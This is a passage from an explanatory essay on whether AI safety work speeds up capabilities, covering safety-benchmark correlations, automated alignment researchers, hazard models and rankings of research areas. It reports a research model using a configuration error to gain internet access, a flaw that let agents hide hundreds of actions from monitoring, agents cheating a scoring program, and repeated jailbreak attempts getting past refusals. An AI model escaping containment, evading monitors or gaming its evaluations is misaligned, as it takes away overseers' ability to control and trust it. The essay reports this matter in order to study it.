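But the same work let OpenAI resume training that it had stopped. That sped up capability progress only if the company would otherwise have kept the large run paused. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it would have, because OpenAI imposed the pause and set the conditions for ending it.

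In this case the acceleration was probably small. The hold on the large run lasted weeks, so having the safeguards ready in July would have saved OpenAI only weeks. The effect could be much larger if a future safeguard takes years to develop and a company actually waits for it.

The greater concern is whether the conditions were strict enough. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 percent chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI's classifiers and account monitoring should stop some of the attempts that the model doesn't refuse. Still, a failure rate that would be tolerable for a single attempt can be too high when people can keep trying.

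Less than a month after the restart, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed training on October 1 after cutting off internet access and fixing flaws that its own agents had found. This suggests that OpenAI had waited for the safety work, but that its August requirements were too weak and let training restart before it could reliably contain its models.

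OpenAI has since held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company's requirements slow releases but give it "greater confidence to safely move forward". Whether that confidence is justified depends partly on outside checks. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs when they published their findings in October.

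## Does progress in capabilities also produce safety?

Knowledge can also flow from capability research to safety. A more capable model might behave more safely without anyone working on safety, because it makes fewer mistakes and understands instructions better. It might also help safety researchers, who could study it or use it to do some of their research. In Donald's model, flows like these help a lagging field catch up. If AI works the same way, some safety problems will shrink as models improve, and funders can spend their money on the others.

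### Which safety scores rise with capability

In 2024, Ren and colleagues tested which safety benchmarks track general capability. Their method in *Safetywashing* had three steps.

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the scores on the same scale.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This sum, which captured about 71 percent of the variation, became each model's capability score.
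3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

A correlation of 100 percent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 percent means one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40 percent as low. The table gives some of their results.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
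|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text-based games | −49.9% |
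| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied were closely tied to capability. More capable models knew more about ethics but behaved less ethically in games and flattered users more. They suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure capability while tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against assuming this about any benchmark without checking.

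The scoring rule can matter as much as the subject. Researchers often measure calibration with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a model that is equally confident in every answer, it works out as:

Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. A model that is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.24. A model that is always certain but right only 90 percent of the time is overconfident, yet it gets a better (lower) score of 0.10. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure based only on the first term.

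These correlations show which safety scores rise with capability, but they don't measure how much safety research advances capability. They are also uncertain evidence that capability itself improves safety, because the companies that train the most capable models may also do the most safety training.

### Tests on newer models

The strongest models in the 2024 study included Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are now far behind the frontier. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found some of the same problems. For example, model rankings on tests of ethics and bias matched rankings on capability tests more closely than they matched one another. The main findings held for models released both before and after October 2024.

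One widely used bias test shows how this happens. In one question, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might choose the man because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Developers often report accuracy on this test as their only measure of bias.

Desai and colleagues also found that two benchmarks correlated more strongly if they shared a scoring format, such as multiple choice, than if they were meant to measure the same thing. Some of the correlation between safety and capability scores may therefore come from the format of the tests.

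Tests of what models choose to do show a weaker and less stable pattern. *PropensityBench* (November 2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous capabilities, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured capability with knowledge tests and compared it with two kinds of safe behaviour. Among 21 models, capability had a correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. Adding about 20 models moved these correlations to −0.16 and 0.34, although both changes were within the margin of error.

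That study was exploratory, but it shows how far a small sample can mislead. Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared across 18 models (0.02). Capability also left most of the differences in behaviour unexplained. Among the more capable models, scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks ranged from 0.01 to the maximum of 1.

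Newer models from the same developer aren't reliably safer. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a human rights benchmark, scores models on capability and on avoiding physical and social harm. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm.

A model can also appear safer just because it is more competent. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested models that plan physical actions, as a robot's controller would. It separated feasibility, or whether a plan would work, from safety awareness. The share of plans that were both feasible and safe was close to the product of the two rates:

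- For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 0.5 percent feasible × 41.4 percent safety-aware = 0.2 percent.
- For one with 405 billion parameters, 52.5 percent × 52 percent = 27 percent.

Even if its safety awareness had not improved, the larger model would have reached about 22 percent, so most of its gain in "safety" came from making plans that worked.

*LPS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, provides some evidence that safety improves with capability. It tested agents that operate computers. Even after excluding runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, it found that models that followed instructions better tended to act more safely, particularly closed models. The paper suggests that safety training may be part of the reason, so the result can't be credited to capability alone.

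### Automated alignment researchers

Capable models can also be research tools. Petri, for example, is an AI auditor that tries to provoke deception, sabotage and other misbehaviour from another model in realistic conversations. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, calls it the first alignment metric that researchers can steadily improve on. AEI's *ai has been a race to the bottom towards alignment* reports that misbehaviour in Petri audits fell substantially during 2025. But progress on known failures doesn't rule out unknown ones. Anthropic reports great progress on its earlier blackmail tests, yet researchers who used Petri to explore simulated deployments found new kinds of worrying behaviour.

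Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents do the research themselves. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and their task was to train small open models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters, out of ten bad habits:

- sycophancy
- giving in to jailbreaks
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the material a model is processing
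- seeking power
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating the same cycle.

1. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a method and wrote a short paper describing it.
2. A separate monitor checked the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied the answers of a stronger model.
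3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks. It disqualified methods that significantly reduced the model's knowledge, mathematical ability or instruction-following.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

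The program combined the benchmark scores using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 33 percent but a geometric mean of zero. This pushed the agents towards methods that improved behaviour in general.

The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced misbehaviour in almost all of the Petri audits.

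For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results.

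Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers had to submit their ideas without testing or revising them, while the agents could learn from each attempt. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have done better.

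Chen and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly less capable model, a harder task. Over about 60 hours, it developed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received only part of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 percent on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. If this works more widely, developers could use each model to help align a more capable successor.

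All this work had a clear measure of success, which much alignment research lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many important tasks are hard for people to check, so automated research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that wasn't aligned. This could happen even if no agent tried to deceive anyone, but some agents do cheat. Chen and colleagues detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often when an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping to score higher by chance.

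The study gives good evidence that capability progress can help safety research, but not that it helps safety research more than capability research. Capability researchers could run the same cycle with capability benchmarks instead. Chen and colleagues expect alignment to improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Some alignment failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and testing a fix for those would take far longer than half an hour.

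### Does safety research need the most advanced models?

Some people conclude that slowing AI development would slow safety research too. *Against racing to AGI* opposes a race but sets out two reasons for this view. The first is that safety researchers need powerful models to study, because findings about weak models may not apply to strong ones. The second is that they may need powerful models to help with the research. If safety progress depends on powerful models in both ways, slowing AI development brings fewer benefits and a race does less harm.

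Evidence on the first reason is mixed. Christiano's experience with debate supports it, because the method needed much larger models than he had expected. But the 2026 analysis of safety papers and posts found that very few depended on the most capable models of their time, and Chen and colleagues' methods carried over from small models to larger ones. These two findings concern problems researchers can already study, though, and the most important problems might appear only in models nobody has built yet.

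*Against racing to AGI* replies that racing would undermine technical safety research because speed leaves less room for caution. A race brings each new level of capability sooner but shortens the time researchers have before the next one. Suppose studying a new kind of model and fixing its faults takes nine months. If a more capable generation arrives every 12 months, researchers can finish before the next one arrives. If a race cuts the interval to four months, two more generations will have arrived by the time they finish, perhaps with new faults.

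The need for advanced models therefore justifies reaching a given level of capability, but it doesn't justify moving quickly to the next one. A company could train a powerful model, give safety researchers access to it and wait before training another. Automated researchers weaken this reply somewhat, because they could get more done in four months than people can. But they would help less with experiments that take a long time to run, and people would still have to decide whether to trust the results.

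### Speeding up only the useful capabilities

Another proposal is to advance the capabilities that safety research needs most, and others as little as possible, so that AI can automate safety research before it reaches more dangerous milestones. The usual target is conceptual reasoning, which deals with questions whose answers nobody can look up or test, such as those in philosophy. Alignment research seems to involve more of these questions than capability research does.

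Suppose AI will reach a dangerous milestone in 34 months and be able to automate safety research in 36. A project on conceptual reasoning then brings automated safety research forward by eight months, to month 28, and the dangerous milestone forward by four, to month 30. Automated safety research now arrives two months before the milestone instead of two months after it. But other work to prepare for the milestone has four fewer months to finish. A team that needs 32 months to develop a way of verifying how countries use their computing power would have finished in time without the project, but will now finish two months too late.

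The proposal depends on keeping its side effect on capabilities small, and critics doubt that this is possible. Poor judgement and unreliability on questions without a checkable answer also hold back AI systems that do capability research, so fixing these faults would probably speed up both safety and capability research. Narrow improvements can also have broad effects. Training models on logic puzzles has improved their mathematics, and the instruction to "think step by step" helped inspire today's reasoning models. Supporters sometimes reply that a small project can't add much to capabilities when companies already spend billions of dollars on them. But if companies have neglected conceptual reasoning enough for a small project to make real progress on it, they may have neglected its commercial uses too.

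Critics also question whether lack of ability is the main obstacle to using models for alignment research. A model that is very good at this research is of little use if its developers can't trust its conclusions, and greater ability could make a misaligned model more dangerous. Conceptual reasoning may improve anyway as models grow, but trustworthiness may not. These critics would rather work directly on making models trustworthy, for example by stopping them from recognising when they are being tested.

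The strongest evidence for the proposal would be a technique that made models much better at philosophy but no better at designing experiments or choosing research projects. At least one critic says that successful examples of this would change their mind.

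## When does safety work that also advances capabilities still reduce risk?

Neither the ratio of safety knowledge to capability knowledge nor the gap between them shows whether a research project made a catastrophe more or less likely. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the world has 10 units of safety knowledge and 100 units of capability knowledge, and a project adds 2 units of safety and 5 of capability. The ratio rises from 0.10 to 0.114, which suggests that safety is catching up, but the gap widens from 90 to 93 units, which suggests that it is falling behind.

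### The ratio criterion

Under the ratio criterion, a project counts as progress if it increases safety by a larger percentage than capability. This project meets the criterion because it increases safety by 20 percent and capability by 5 percent. Donald's model of clean and dirty technology measures progress the same way.

The test is easy to pass when safety starts out low relative to capability. If safety is at 10 and capability is at 100, a project raises the ratio of safety to capability if it adds more than 1 unit of safety for every 10 of capability. A project that adds 1.1 units of safety and 10 of capability therefore passes, although nearly everything it produces is capability. If safety started at 50, the same project would lower the ratio.

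The improvement is also limited. If researchers repeated the original project ten times, safety would reach 30 and capability 150, a ratio of 0.20. Further repetitions would keep increasing capability, but the ratio would always stay below 0.40 because the project produces 2 units of safety for every 5 of capability.

The gap between safety and capability is no better as a test, because the two have no common unit, so the gap depends on the units chosen for each. If researchers measured safety in units a tenth as large, safety would start at 100, equal to capability. The same project would then add 20 units of safety and put safety 15 units ahead.

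### The level criterion

Under the level criterion, a project counts as progress if the resulting amounts of safety and capability lower total risk. Applying it requires two more numbers. The marginal value of safety is how much one more unit of safety lowers the risk, and the marginal danger of capability is how much one more unit of capability raises it. For a small project:

change in risk = capability gain × marginal danger of capability − safety gain × marginal value of safety

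The project therefore lowers risk only if

safety gain × marginal value of safety > capability gain × marginal danger of capability

A project that adds 2 units of safety and 5 units of capability reduces risk only if a unit of safety lowers risk by more than 2.5 times as much as a unit of capability raises it. Suppose each unit of capability adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of catastrophe. If a unit of safety removes 0.04 points, the project removes 0.08 points and adds 0.05, so the risk falls. If a unit of safety removes only 0.02 points, the project removes 0.04 points and adds 0.05, so the risk rises. The ratio of safety to capability improves to 0.114 in both cases.

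People who judge projects by the ratio or the gap make hidden assumptions about these two numbers. If risk depends only on the ratio, a unit of safety offsets 10 units of capability at the starting levels, but if it depends only on the gap, a unit of safety offsets exactly one unit of capability. So two funders can agree on what a project will produce and still disagree about whether to fund it.

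The marginal value of safety research also depends on what developers do with it. A technique that no company adopts adds no safety, so even a tiny capability gain would make it harmful on balance.

### Gan's hazard equation

The economist Li Gan gives danger and safety a definite mathematical form in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts. The hazard is the chance each month that people permanently lose control of AI, if they haven't already:

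monthly hazard = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × e^(−safety knowledge)

State risk is the danger of having models of a given capability in use, and it accumulates every month. Step risk is the danger of training a more capable model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it accumulates with each advance. Both rise with capability in Gan's calibration. Safety knowledge lowers both by the same proportion, and adding 0.69 units halves them.

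In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion paper, Gan calculates that a year of safety research at the paper's baseline scale adds about 1.03 units of safety knowledge, which multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36. Suppose that year's work also makes AI more capable, and that this would double the hazard if safety knowledge stayed the same. Together, the two effects would multiply the hazard by about 0.72, a 28 percent reduction. The work would raise the hazard only if its capability gains alone multiplied it by more than about 2.8.

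These figures come from a scenario, not measurements. Gan took the main inputs from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that group's worked example, development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in loss of control. The baseline assumes that safety knowledge works as well on later models as on the ones researchers studied. In a variant where early knowledge loses half its protective effect by the end of the takeoff period, the risk at full speed is 87 percent.

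### How speed affects state risk and step risk

The calculation above treats the extra capability as a permanent addition. But other researchers would probably have produced most of it anyway, so the safety project brings the danger forward by some number of months. How much harm this does depends on the kind of risk.

Suppose AI has to pass through a dangerous stage with a state risk of 1 percent a month, and the advances needed to get through it carry a total step risk of 5 percent. Adding up such small risks only slightly overstates the total.

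| Time spent in the stage | State risk | Step risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| 5 months | 5% | 5% | 10% |

Moving faster is safer, all else equal, but it gives safety researchers less time to learn. In Gan's baseline, each extra month of safety research cuts all later hazard by about 8 percent. Waiting a month is therefore worthwhile if 8 percent of the remaining hazard is larger than the state risk of that month. If the remaining hazard adds up to 40 percent, waiting removes about 3 percentage points of risk and adds 1. If it adds up to only 10 percent, waiting removes about 0.8 points and still adds 1.

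Under Gan's baseline assumptions, slowing capability research reduces risk. The monthly hazards at full speed add up to 1.39, which corresponds to the 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Slowing the research enough to finish a month later would lower that sum by about 0.083, or 6 percent.

Gan finds that when about 15 percent of compute goes to safety, slower capability research reduces risk only if safety research is at least about 16 percent as productive as the baseline assumes. If researchers learned nothing in the extra time, delay would only prolong exposure to the risk. When safety work speeds up capabilities, the harm therefore depends on how well other safety researchers would have used the lost time.

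### Can faster progress make people safer?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that faster technological progress usually improves humanity's chance of long-term survival. In the paper's simplest model, the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. If that risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast technology advances. If advanced technology eventually makes the world safe, faster progress means fewer years spent at dangerous levels of technology before then.

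Stopping is the worst choice in this model, because even a small yearly risk leads to catastrophe if it continues forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a setback that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the following century's nuclear standoffs again.

Government policy strengthens the argument. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up more consumption for safety. Under such policy, the risk rises at first and later falls. In one example, technology improves by 2 percent a year, the current risk is 0.1 percent a year, and humanity has about a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

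The argument is weaker for step risk, which they call transition risk. Doubling the speed of progress halves the time it takes to make a given set of advances:

- If the yearly risk doubles too, the total stays the same.
- If the yearly risk quadruples, perhaps because researchers have less time to check each experiment, the total doubles.
- If the yearly risk rises by only half, the total falls by a quarter.

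Policy can also help, because faster progress encourages stricter precautions and some precautions cover many experiments at once. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases protects people no matter how many laboratories are operating, whereas safety equipment has to be bought for each laboratory.

If both kinds of risk exist, the safest speed may lie between stopping and going as fast as possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a later version of the paper that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

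This seems to favour safety research that also advances capabilities, but the main result covers only accelerations that speed up everything relevant to risk together. The project that adds 2 units of safety and 5 of capability can be divided into two parts. The first adds 0.5 units of safety and all 5 of capability, so both stocks grow by 5 percent. The second adds the other 1.5 units of safety. If growing both stocks together is harmless, the whole project lowers risk, and so does any other project that improves the ratio of safety to capability.

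AI research can't provide a fully balanced acceleration, though, because it doesn't automatically speed up the laws, treaties and institutions that also affect the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can go wrong when only technology speeds up:

hazard = (1 + t)^k ÷ (1 + t)²

Here t is time, the top of the fraction represents technology, and the bottom represents protections that improve on a fixed schedule. A higher k means faster technological progress. At k = 0.5, the hazards add up to 2 over all future time, and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. At k = 0.8, they add up to 5, and the chance is under 1 percent. At k = 1 or more, the total is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. AI resembles this example if capabilities speed up while public institutions keep to their usual pace.

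Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that their policy results assume governments use policy optimally, and that their paper is not an argument against regulating risky technology. One can also favor faster progress in general and still want to change the order in which technologies arrive. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that even several years of differential technological development could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

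### A rough estimate of the cost

In an online discussion about whether safety researchers should avoid advancing capabilities, one commenter estimated the harm using three factors:

- **A** is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers. The commenter put it at 1 to 10 percent, depending on the definition of safety.
- **B** is how much safety researchers advance capabilities, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. The guess was 10 percent.
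- **C** is how many months of safety progress it takes to make up for bringing capabilities forward by one month. The guess was 10.

In a month, safety researchers produce a month of safety progress. They also bring capabilities forward by A × B months, and each of those months does C times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good. So:

cost ÷ benefit = A × B × C

If A is 1 percent, the result is 1% × 10% × 10 = 1 percent. If A is 10 percent, the result is 10 percent. The estimate applies the level criterion to the whole field and measures progress in months. Safety research lowers risk as long as the result is below 100 percent.

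The commenter thought the true figure was nearer 1 percent, because capability research accounts for less than 30 percent of what speeds up AI. The rest includes more computing power, experience with products and a growing pool of skilled people. Avoiding the side effects also hinders safety research. If safety researchers abandoned 30 percent of their possible topics, they would crowd into the others and get in one another's way. The commenter guessed that this would be at least two to four times as harmful as cutting every topic back evenly.

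### The three factors in 2026

The range for A still looks reasonable. Gan cites Anthropic's estimate, based on rough labels, that safety work received about 6 percent of the company's research compute in one week of 2026. But a low A reduces the estimated harm relative to the benefit, because each project makes up a larger share of safety progress when few people work on safety. If safety researchers became a third of the field and the other factors stayed the same, the harm would rise to 33 percent of the benefit.

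B varies too much between projects for its average to be a good guide to any one of them. Protecting models from theft probably adds almost nothing to their capabilities, while RLHF made them a good deal more useful. Suppose 95 of 100 equally valuable safety projects have no side effects, and each of the other five advances capabilities twice as much as direct capability work would. B is then 200 percent for those five and averages 10 percent across all 100. If A is 6 percent and C is 10, the side effects cancel only 6 percent of the field's total benefit. But each of the five does harm equal to 120 percent of its own benefit, so the field would reduce risk more without them.

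The commenter's 30 percent correction also fails for some projects. It assumes that safety work doesn't affect the other causes of progress, but some safety work attracts investment, which pays for more computing power.

C is the most uncertain factor. A value of 10 means safety research is only about a tenth of the useful preparation that extra time allows. The commenter expected C to rise as the rest of the world began to respond to AI, and that response has begun. As Gan describes, six leading AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits in September 2026. If C were now 30, with A at 6 percent and B at 10 percent, the cost would be 18 percent of the benefit.

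Gan's model implies a much lower C. Finishing the takeoff period a month later lowers the total hazard by 0.083, while starting it with an extra month of safety knowledge lowers the total by about 0.11, so C is about 0.7. C is low because extra time helps in the model only by allowing more safety research, and the extra state risk offsets part of that benefit. Someone who expects governments to use the time well should choose a much higher number.

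Gan also simulated safety research that advances capabilities as a side effect. In one case, safety's share of compute rises from 5 to 14.5 percent, with the increase taken from customers' share, and each unit of safety compute advances capabilities as much as a fifth of a unit of capability compute. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58.7 percent, compared with 58.1 percent if safety work has no side effects. Measured by total hazard, the side effects cancel about 3 percent of the benefit. The simulation shows that safety work can advance capabilities noticeably and still reduce risk, but it isn't independent support for the forum estimate because Gan chose the size of the side effect.

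### Why some researchers think the cost is much higher

The commenter had the impression that many people in AI safety put B at around 100 percent, and at around 1,000 percent for the best alignment work. A figure that high would make sense if a rare insight into how models work could help thousands of capability researchers. The table shows the harm as a share of the benefit when A is 6 percent.

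| | C = 0.7 | C = 10 | C = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B = 10% | 0.4% | 6% | 18% |
| B = 100% | 4% | 60% | 180% |
| B = 1,000% | 42% | 600% | 1,800% |

Another argument that advancing capabilities does a lot of harm is that alignment researchers have to solve their problems in sequence, while capability researchers can divide theirs among more people. Suppose alignment requires five stages of work, each taking two years however many people work on it. If powerful AI is ten years away, researchers will finish just in time. If a safety project brings powerful AI forward by three months, they will still be working on the last stage when it arrives.

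On this view, C is very high and early acceleration is as harmful as late acceleration, because the researchers need every month of the ten years. The commenter thought instead that C was much lower than 10 in the past, when few people were preparing usefully. But an early advance can also attract investors and competitors, leading to further advances, as RLHF's main critic said ChatGPT did. If C is 10 and RLHF caused at least four to eight weeks of acceleration, as the critic estimated, it would have had to produce at least 40 to 80 weeks of the whole field's safety progress to make up for it.

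The commenter disagreed that alignment work has to be done in sequence and had seen no real evidence that it does. The automated researchers that Chen and colleagues tested have since made progress by working in parallel, which is some evidence that it doesn't, but they did so only on failures that were already well understood and easy to measure. Problems that researchers can't yet define may still take years of sequential work.

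Another reason people may call a safety project harmful on balance is that they doubt it makes anyone safer. The commenter thought this was the most common reason. If a project doesn't make anyone safer, its effect on capabilities hardly matters to the funding decision, because the project wouldn't be worth funding even without side effects.

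## Can safety research areas be ranked by how much they advance capabilities?

Assessing every project's effect on capabilities takes time, so a funder might prefer to rank whole research areas. Nobody appears to have published a ranking based on measurements. A forum post, *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, said that nobody seemed to have systematically evaluated the trade-off between safety and capabilities. It also warned that safety researchers may worry too little about advancing capabilities because they want to continue their research.

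### Beating the default

Many safety scores rise with capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to show that a method improves safety more than a gain in general capability would have. The researcher measures how the method changes a safety score and scores that track general capability, then compares the results with those of ordinary models.

Suppose ordinary image models gain half a point in anomaly detection for each extra point of accuracy. A method that raises accuracy by 10 points and detection by 5 fails the test, because an ordinary model with the same accuracy would detect anomalies just as well. A method that raises accuracy by 4 points and detection by 6 passes, since accuracy accounts for only 2 of the 6 points. A method that raises detection by 3 points and leaves accuracy unchanged also passes. It also meets the stricter standard Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest for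 more cautious researchers, which is to avoid capability gains altogether.

Critics of the stricter standard think it would rule out too much, including RLHF and some work on robustness. They don't think a small delay in AI adoption is worth giving up realistic approaches to safety. In the example, one of the two passing methods improves detection by 3 points more than the other. Whether that is worth 4 points of added accuracy depends on how dangerous the extra capability is.

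The test applies to methods, so ranking areas would mean running it on a fair sample of methods from each. Hendrycks and Mazeika report results for only one area, anomaly detection. They rate 12 safety problems from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability, but not for capability externalities. They treat low externalities as a condition that work on every problem should meet. They include one of the 12, using machine learning to improve political leaders' decisions, only tentatively because its side effects might be hard to avoid.

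Hendrycks and Mazeika offer a questionnaire for effects that are hard to measure. Researchers name a way their work could hasten general capabilities, and say whether people with more education or greater cognitive ability tend to be better at the skill in question. A "yes" to the second question is a warning sign, as it would be for mathematical reasoning but not for kindness. No single answer is decisive, and researchers assess their own work, so the questionnaire offers little protection against wishful thinking.

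### Four areas compared by expert judgement

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four areas in which states such as the United States and China might work together. The table gives the paper's ratings of the risks that cooperation in each area would advance the global frontier of AI capabilities, improve a rival's position, reveal sensitive information or give a rival the chance to do harm.

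| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival | Reveals sensitive information | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

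Shared protocols include company safety frameworks and standards for reporting AI incidents. They rank best because writing one mostly means codifying what all the parties already know.

Verification mechanisms check claims about AI, such as how much computing power a company used in a training run. Checking a claim doesn't usually improve the system, and the parties can agree in advance what to check. For example, the Open Skies Treaty allowed observation flights over other countries' territory to carry only certified sensors with a set resolution. Some verification research is riskier, such as formal verification, which tries to prove that a system meets a specification and might reveal properties that the developers didn't know about. A rival who helps build a verification tool might also hide a flaw in it and later use the flaw to fake compliance.

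Infrastructure advances capabilities more because capability researchers can use the same computing clusters and software, although so much already exists that a little more may hardly matter. Evaluators often look for ways to get the best performance out of a model, and developers can use those methods too.

Bucknall and colleagues also describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons. AI developers would find it harder to do the same with a training method that works by changing the model itself.

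Bucknall and colleagues rated the areas by judgement. They give a reason for each rating but don't claim to have identified the most suitable areas for cooperation. On the frontier question, which matters most to a safety funder, they use only two neighbouring ratings, so that question barely separates the areas. Much of the lead held by protocols and verification comes from the questions about secrets and sabotage. The comparison also leaves out alignment training and most interpretability research, where side effects are more disputed.

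*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar list of areas that competitors could share, including certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. It compares this to Boeing and Airbus sharing aviation safety information. But the list isn't independent support, because the paper cites Bucknall and colleagues and several people contributed to both documents.

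### A provisional ranking

The next table combines these judgements with the evidence on individual areas. The rows run roughly from the smallest likely effect on capabilities to the largest, but the order of neighbouring rows means little.

| Research area | Likely effect | Main route to capabilities | Evidence for the placing | How contested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared protocols | Very low | Permission: a company that meets the standard can proceed | Argument alone | Little, but few people have examined it |
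| Verification mechanisms | Very low | Reuse: formal methods might reveal unknown properties | Argument alone | Little, but few people have examined it |
| Power aversion (training systems not to gain more power than they need) | Low, perhaps negative | None obvious | Argument alone | Little; the doubt is whether anyone would use it |
| Protecting models from theft | Low | Investment: a model that competitors can't copy earns more | Argument alone | Little |
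| Anomaly detection | Low for some methods | Product: the system can flag unfamiliar inputs | Measurements on image models | Little, but the models are old |
| Honesty and calibration | Low to moderate | Product: users have less to check | Comparisons across many models | Moderately; it depends on the meaning of "capability" |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Low to moderate | Reuse: developers can train on the tests | A few mild cases, otherwise argument | Moderately |
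| Interpretability | Moderate, could rise | Reuse: new designs and training signals | Experiments, mostly on small models | Strongly |
| Finding software flaws with AI | High | Product: attackers and defenders need the same skills | Tests on simulated networks | Little on the capability gain, more on whether defenders benefit first |
| Reliability over many steps | High | Product: agents can complete longer tasks | Calculations and experiments | Little on the direction, more on the size |
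| RLHF | High | Product and investment | Experiments on usefulness, guesses about timing | Strongly |

Four of the five lowest rankings are based on argument alone. That could mean work in these areas has few side effects, or that nobody has looked for them. RLHF's side effects became obvious because companies used it in products with millions of users. Power aversion has not been tested on that scale, and only a handful of people were working on it in 2022.

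### Differences within an area

In a 2022 forum post, Hendrycks and a co-author discussed the capability externalities of safety areas one at a time. They expected power aversion to reduce capabilities by default, because it limits a system's options. For other areas, their answer depended on the project:

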